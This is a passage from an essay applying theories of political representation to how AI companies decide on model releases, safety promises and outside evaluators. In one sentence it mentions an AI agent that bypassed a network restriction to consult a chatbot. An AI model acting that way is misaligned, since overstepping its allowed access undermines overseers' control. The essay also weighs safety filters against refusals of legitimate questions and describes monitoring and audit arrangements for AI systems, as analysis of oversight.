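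This puts the burden of proof on the representative. In the hypothetical release, where the model has passed its tests but 60% of people want a delay, the board would have to start by assuming it should wait. To release the model now, it would need a reason why waiting would hurt people, perhaps that the model can find faults in hospital software that criminals are already exploiting. Showing that the model is safe would not be enough, since it would still be safe in six months. In the reverse case, where 60% want the immediate release of a model that failed its tests, the failed tests would be a good enough explanation for refusing.

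The rule also fits Burke's distinction between judgment and will, because it is easier to show people that they are wrong about a fact than to explain why they shouldn't have what they want.

But Pitkin was writing mainly about representatives whom voters can dismiss if an explanation doesn't convince them. An unelected company would judge its own explanation, and would probably accept it. The rule is also hard to apply when the public is divided. A delay might be good for teachers and bad for patients, so the board could not honestly give both groups the same explanation.

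### Changing role with the issue

Many legislators don't stick to one model. In *The Role of the Representative* (1959), Heinz Eulau and colleagues reported on interviews with legislators in California, New Jersey, Ohio and Tennessee about how they saw their job. Almost two thirds of those the researchers could classify described themselves as trustees, and about one in seven as delegates. The researchers called the rest, nearly a quarter, "politicos", who acted as trustees on some issues and delegates on others, or tried to be both at once.

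These were only legislators' descriptions of themselves, but voting records show something similar. Warren Miller and Donald Stokes (1963) compared votes in the US House of Representatives with opinion in members' districts. The two matched fairly closely on civil rights and hardly at all on foreign policy.

A politico on an AI company's board might follow the public on whether a chatbot may write erotica and rely on her own judgment about whether it could help someone make a virus. But Eulau and colleagues were describing what legislators did, and gave no rule for choosing between the roles. In the hypothetical release, a board that wanted revenue could act as a trustee when the test results supported release and as a delegate when the public wanted it. It would then release the model in both cases, even when the model had failed its tests, and could cite a theory of representation to justify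 each decision.

A board can't do this if somebody else has already decided which role it must play on which questions.

### Citizens set the aims and experts choose the means

In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the philosopher Thomas Christiano proposed that citizens choose society's aims and decide how much of one aim to give up for another, while legislators, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. A legislator would therefore be roughly a delegate about aims and a trustee about means. Most people have too little time to study every policy, but they can still form a view about what they want society to achieve, and technical knowledge doesn't give anyone's view on that more weight.

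On Christiano's view, a survey should cover the public's aims rather than whether to delay a release, because delay is a means. The public should decide, for example, how much extra risk of an attack on hospitals it would accept to get a new medicine a year earlier. The board could then work out whether releasing the model or delaying it better fits that answer. If people want the delay for its own sake, so that their lives change more slowly, it is part of their aim and the board should respect it.

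Critics of this kind of division object that choosing the means also involves choosing between values. Suppose everyone agrees that a chatbot should not help people make biological weapons. In one month it receives a million legitimate questions about biology and 1,000 dangerous ones. A strict filter lets through 10 of the dangerous questions but blocks 50,000 legitimate ones. A looser filter lets through 50 dangerous questions and blocks 10,000 legitimate ones.

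| Filter | Dangerous questions answered | Legitimate questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 50,000 |
| Looser | 50 | 10,000 |

An engineer who picks the strict filter prevents 40 dangerous answers but also causes 40,000 refusals to students, doctors and others with good reasons to ask, or 1,000 refusals for each dangerous answer prevented. The strict filter may well be worth it, but the engineer needs to know more than how filters work to judge whether it is.

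Christiano can reply that access to science is one of the public's aims, so citizens could decide for themselves how many refusals are acceptable. They could do this for a few important choices, but an AI company makes thousands. The division also works badly if people have to choose their aims before they know what they would have to give up for each. It works better if experts explain the trade-offs of several options and the public can change its mind, though whoever selects the options could leave out one they dislike.

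### Mansbridge's four forms of representation

In traditional representation, which Mansbridge (2003) called promissory, candidates make promises and voters see whether they keep them. She argued that political scientists had found several other legitimate kinds of representation, and she described three.

In anticipatory representation, a legislator tries to do what voters will approve of at the next election. Their views may change by then, so she has reason both to inform them and to manipulate them. In gyroscopic representation, she follows her own principles and common sense, much as a gyroscope keeps its direction, and voters choose her because they like where those principles lead. In surrogate representation, she speaks for people outside her district who can't vote for her. Mansbridge's example is Barney Frank, a gay congressman from Massachusetts who saw himself as representing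 gay people across the United States.

Under each of these forms, an AI company's board would respond differently to the 60% who want a delay. A promissory board would have to wait if it had promised never to release a model against the wishes of a majority. An anticipatory board would ask what people will think of the release in a year, and would probably care most about customers and investors, who can reward or punish it. A gyroscopic board would release the model if its own principles favoured release. A surrogate board would consider how the release would affect people whom nobody else in the room represented.

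A company that claims to act for humanity claims to be a surrogate for nearly everyone. Surrogate representation differs from Burke's virtual representation mainly in that Mansbridge judges the whole system of representation rather than each surrogate. Frank did not have to speak for every American, because other members of Congress spoke for other groups. So a board of honest directors from the same industry and the same few cities could still fail by her standard, because nobody on it would speak for a nurse in Lagos.

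Mansbridge thought there was more than one way to be a good representative and gave each form its own standards. Critics can use these standards to criticize a board, but they don't determine which form the board should follow when two conflict.

### Choosing the right people and asking them for reasons

Mansbridge later developed the gyroscopic form into a fuller alternative to trusteeship in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (2009), which contrasts two ways of getting someone to act for you. In the sanctions model, you assume that the person's interests conflict with yours, so you watch them, reward good behaviour and punish bad. In the selection model, you look for someone who already wants what you want for their own reasons. Parents use the selection model when, instead of installing a camera, they look for a babysitter who likes children.

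Selection works better when an agent is hard to watch and has to respond flexibly to unpredictable events. This describes AI companies well. No voter in 2023 could have written sensible instructions about, for example, an AI agent that bypassed a network restriction to consult a chatbot.

People still have to check that a representative shares their aims, and Mansbridge wants them to do this mainly by asking for reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two kinds of accountability in her model. In narrative accountability, the representative explains and the public listens, as when the US Supreme Court publishes an opinion. In deliberative accountability, both sides ask and answer questions to find out whether they still share the same aims. Mansbridge accepts that real systems always use sanctions too, but she would keep them at the "periphery".

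In 2009 Rehfeld criticized Mansbridge's earlier account of the four forms, objecting that gyroscopic representation combined things he wanted to separate. For example, a legislator who follows her own principles might be seeking the good of the whole country or only of her own group. Mansbridge adopted some of his terms in her reply, *Clarifying the Concept of Representation* (2011). She described gyroscopic representatives as relatively self-reliant in judgment and relatively unresponsive to sanctions, and proposed replacing the idea of a "trustee" with the selection model. But she thought that Rehfeld's analysis emphasized the characteristics of individual representatives, and that scholars should also study their relationship with constituents and the wider system, including unelected representatives.

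Rehfeld and Mansbridge were both right about something that matters for AI. Rehfeld's distinctions help show what a director is like, but they don't capture the director's relationship with the public, which is central to Mansbridge's model. Suppose two directors have the same aims, rely on their own judgment and care equally little about losing their seats, but the public chose one after a long debate and a founder chose the other. Both fit the same type among Rehfeld's eight, though he would add that only the first has authority from the public.

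A board that the public had selected could release the model against the wishes of the 60%, provided it explained why and answered questions. But the survey should worry the directors. If the public chose them because they shared its aims, the two should not often disagree unless the directors know something the public doesn't. If the directors can't say what that is, their aims may have changed or the public may have misjudged them.

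The model requires people to choose who represents them. The public didn't select the directors of any AI company or the members of Anthropic's trust, so they don't meet this requirement, even if they are excellent people.

Good selection also has limits. Suppose 80% of candidates share the public's interests, and a selection process accepts 90% of those and 30% of the others. Out of 100 candidates, it accepts 72 who share the public's interests and 6 who don't, which raises the proportion who do from 80% to about 92%. But in the earlier example of hospital software that could kill patients, a company needed more than a 94% chance of choosing correctly before the hospital should rely on it. Candidates who don't share the public's aims would also claim that they do, and an AI company has enough money to make such a claim sound convincing.

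### The representative as an advocate

In *Representation as Advocacy* (2000), the political theorist Nadia Urbinati compares representatives to advocates. The advocate she describes believes in the cause of the people she speaks for but decides for herself how to argue it. She has to listen to the other side and may change her position as a result, which a delegate with fixed orders can't do. Unlike Burke's trustee, she doesn't claim to be an impartial judge of what is good for everyone.

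In the hypothetical release, someone who really wants a delay should therefore argue for it before the board. A survey can show that 60% of people want to wait, but an advocate can also answer the directors' questions and propose a compromise. An advocate for schools might accept the release if the company first gave teachers three months with the model. An advocate for patients might reply that three months is too long.

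In *Representative Democracy* (2006), Urbinati adds that citizens keep a "negative power" between elections to criticize and investigate their representatives and force them to reconsider. She draws on the constitution Condorcet proposed for France in 1793, under which a small group of citizens could start a process that might make the national assembly review a law.

Advocates argue over decisions but can't settle them, so someone else still has to judge. In an AI company that would be the board, which also has its own case to make. Companies already have skilled advocates for their own interests, and a company that chose the public's advocate could pick a weak one to protect those interests.

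### The promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic made one of the clearest promises of any AI steward. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

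In promissory representation, a politician makes her promise to voters, who can remove her if she breaks it. Anthropic published its promise but did not make it to anyone in particular. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as a voluntary framework, and the company's board could change it after consulting the trust. Normally only the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it, but Anthropic in effect released itself.

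Anthropic may still have been right to change the policy, because a pause by one careful company may do the public little good if its rivals carry on. But Anthropic did not have to defend that argument at the next election, as a politician would after breaking a promise because circumstances had changed.

Promises like this one have since acquired some legal force. GovAI notes that safety frameworks were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if they don't. A developer can still change its framework, but within 30 days of a material change it must publish the new version and a justification, which Mansbridge would call narrative accountability.

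Some of Anthropic's later changes allowed for more outside checking. According to its July changelog, one of four revisions made between April and July 2026 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

Any promise to act at a threshold also depends on who decides whether the company has reached it. The policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

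Five days after that review, on 10 November, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing was about the company's research as a whole and the earlier statement was about a single model. But a company that chooses which to measure also has some choice about when its promise applies. METR could disagree in public, which helped, but it could not make Anthropic accept its reading.

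### The promise to let evaluators in

On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman soon said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, so they could watch a model develop and question the staff who make decisions about it. The companies again made their promise to the public, and no member of the public could enforce it.

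Anthropic began to carry it out quickly, naming the consulting firm Accenture as a partner on 18 September. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

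METR has a stronger position. By 15 October six of its employees had office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what they cover. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes these terms and adds that SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing risks from biological and chemical weapons, still needs the company's approval to publish.

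Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be "publicly accountable" but can't publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or would help people with bad intentions. Its answer is to use evaluators, who can hold the two-way conversation that Mansbridge calls deliberative accountability. The public can then read their conclusions.

METR's other report of 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much can still be missing from those conclusions. The work behind it was separate from the September pledge and began earlier. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before. The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

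Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish publicly defended the redactions. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about (reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Pitkin's rule would allow the safety reason, since it concerns the public's interest, but not the commercial one. Readers can't tell how much of the missing evidence the safety reason covers, because only Anthropic and METR have seen it.

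OpenAI was slower. In October it was still "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). That month it dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, evaluators who rely on talking to staff will learn less if staff are afraid to talk.

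At both companies, the steward chooses its own reviewers. Without common rules, evaluators also face what NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls a "lopsided power dynamic". An evaluator who publishes something embarrassing may worry about losing the next contract, much as an official seeking re-election worries about voters.

### The promise at the White House

On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers in the one-page document. Companies are to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team verify that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors to assess it, and have an independent board committee review the audits and enforce repairs.

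The Accord at least has an identifiable recipient, since the companies signed it with an elected president. But it has no formal means of enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding". If the companies made the promise to the US government, the government can release them from it without asking American voters or anyone in other countries.

The companies set their first deadlines on 3 December. They agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the January date to review whether the company has complied. These deadlines make the promise easier to check, but the companies will still hire the auditors, and the committee members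 will be directors of the companies they review.

The government may gain stronger ways to hold companies to their promises. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the framework legal force. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertised outside audits but didn't have them might be deceiving its customers. The commission could therefore enforce some promises, though its job is to protect consumers in the United States.

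### A combined rule

Each of these models leaves a gap that another can fill. Pitkin requires reasons but doesn't say who would judge those of an unelected steward. Urbinati's citizens can make a representative reconsider, but to do so they need to know what the representative did and why. The following rule combines parts of several models.

1. A legislature sets a short list of things that no AI steward may do, such as releasing a model that gives a beginner real help in making a biological weapon. The steward must obey the list even if it thinks the benefits would be worth the risk.
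2. Within those limits, the steward decides by its own judgment of what is good for the people its decision affects, including people who aren't its customers. It may shut down or withhold a model immediately.
3. Before the steward releases a model against the known wishes of most people, it publishes what they want, why it disagrees, its evidence and what would change its mind. If it withholds a model that most people want, it can publish its reasons afterwards. The reasons must concern the public's interests, not the company's profits. If some of the evidence is too dangerous to publish, the steward says so and shows it to the reviewers.
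4. A body that the steward neither appoints nor pays reviews those reasons. It can see all the evidence and question the staff. It can suspend a release if the reasons are inadequate, and it can ask the legislature to take a type of decision away from a steward that repeatedly misuses it.

| Part | Where it comes from | Objection it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prohibitions | Binding instructions, in their limited form, and Christiano's division between aims and means | Capable adults should decide which risks they refuse to take |
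| Discretion | Burke, and Mansbridge's selection model | The public can't study every test, and some decisions can't wait for a vote |
| Published reasons | Pitkin's rule and Mansbridge's narrative accountability | A steward could ignore people without telling them, or hide a commercial motive |
| Outside review | Burke's speech on the East India Company, Urbinati's negative power and Mansbridge's sanctions in reserve | A steward that nobody elected should not judge its own explanations |

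In the hypothetical release, no prohibition applies, so the board may decide that release would be best, but it then has to give its reasons to the 60% who want a delay. If its only reason is that the model is safe, the reviewers could suspend the release, because safety isn't a reason to deny people the time they want. If the board can show that hospitals need the model now, the release could go ahead. In the reverse case, the board withholds the model at once and publishes the failed tests. The reviewers check that the tests are genuine, but they can't order a release.

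That last restriction makes the rule favour caution, because a bad release is harder to undo than a delay. Someone who thinks that every month of delay leads to deaths could reasonably object. People who want the model could still ask their legislature to change the law.

A steward could also avoid the third part by not finding out what people want. Nobody knew what the public thought about GPT-6.1 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI would have had nothing to explain. The review body should therefore run its own surveys and public discussions on the most important decisions and ask people for their reasons as well as their answers. The steward would then have less control over the questions than OpenAI and Anthropic had in their own public-input exercises.

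The fourth part is the furthest from current practice. METR can publish its findings but can't stop a release. Anthropic's trust can approve the company's choice of reviewers, but the trust's members choose one another. A legislature could appoint reviewers for single terms of several years, so they wouldn't need to please anyone to stay on, and pay them from a levy on all AI companies. It would need people who understand the models and don't hope to work for the companies later, and there may be few of them.

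Even good reviewers would depend on tests that are not very good. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to learn from test results how a model will behave in other settings. Reviewers could catch a company that misreported its tests, but they might miss a danger that the tests had missed.

The rule also works only where a legislature has power over the steward. An American law could stop careless companies in the United States from gaining by ignoring the rule, but not careless companies elsewhere. An American review body would also have little reason to consider a farmer in Kenya affected by its decisions. Governments could agree to give other countries seats on the body, or to recognize a suspension by any member's reviewers, but they would then have to decide how to weight votes. Until they do, people outside the country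 where a steward operates could read the steward's published reasons but would have no power to reject them.
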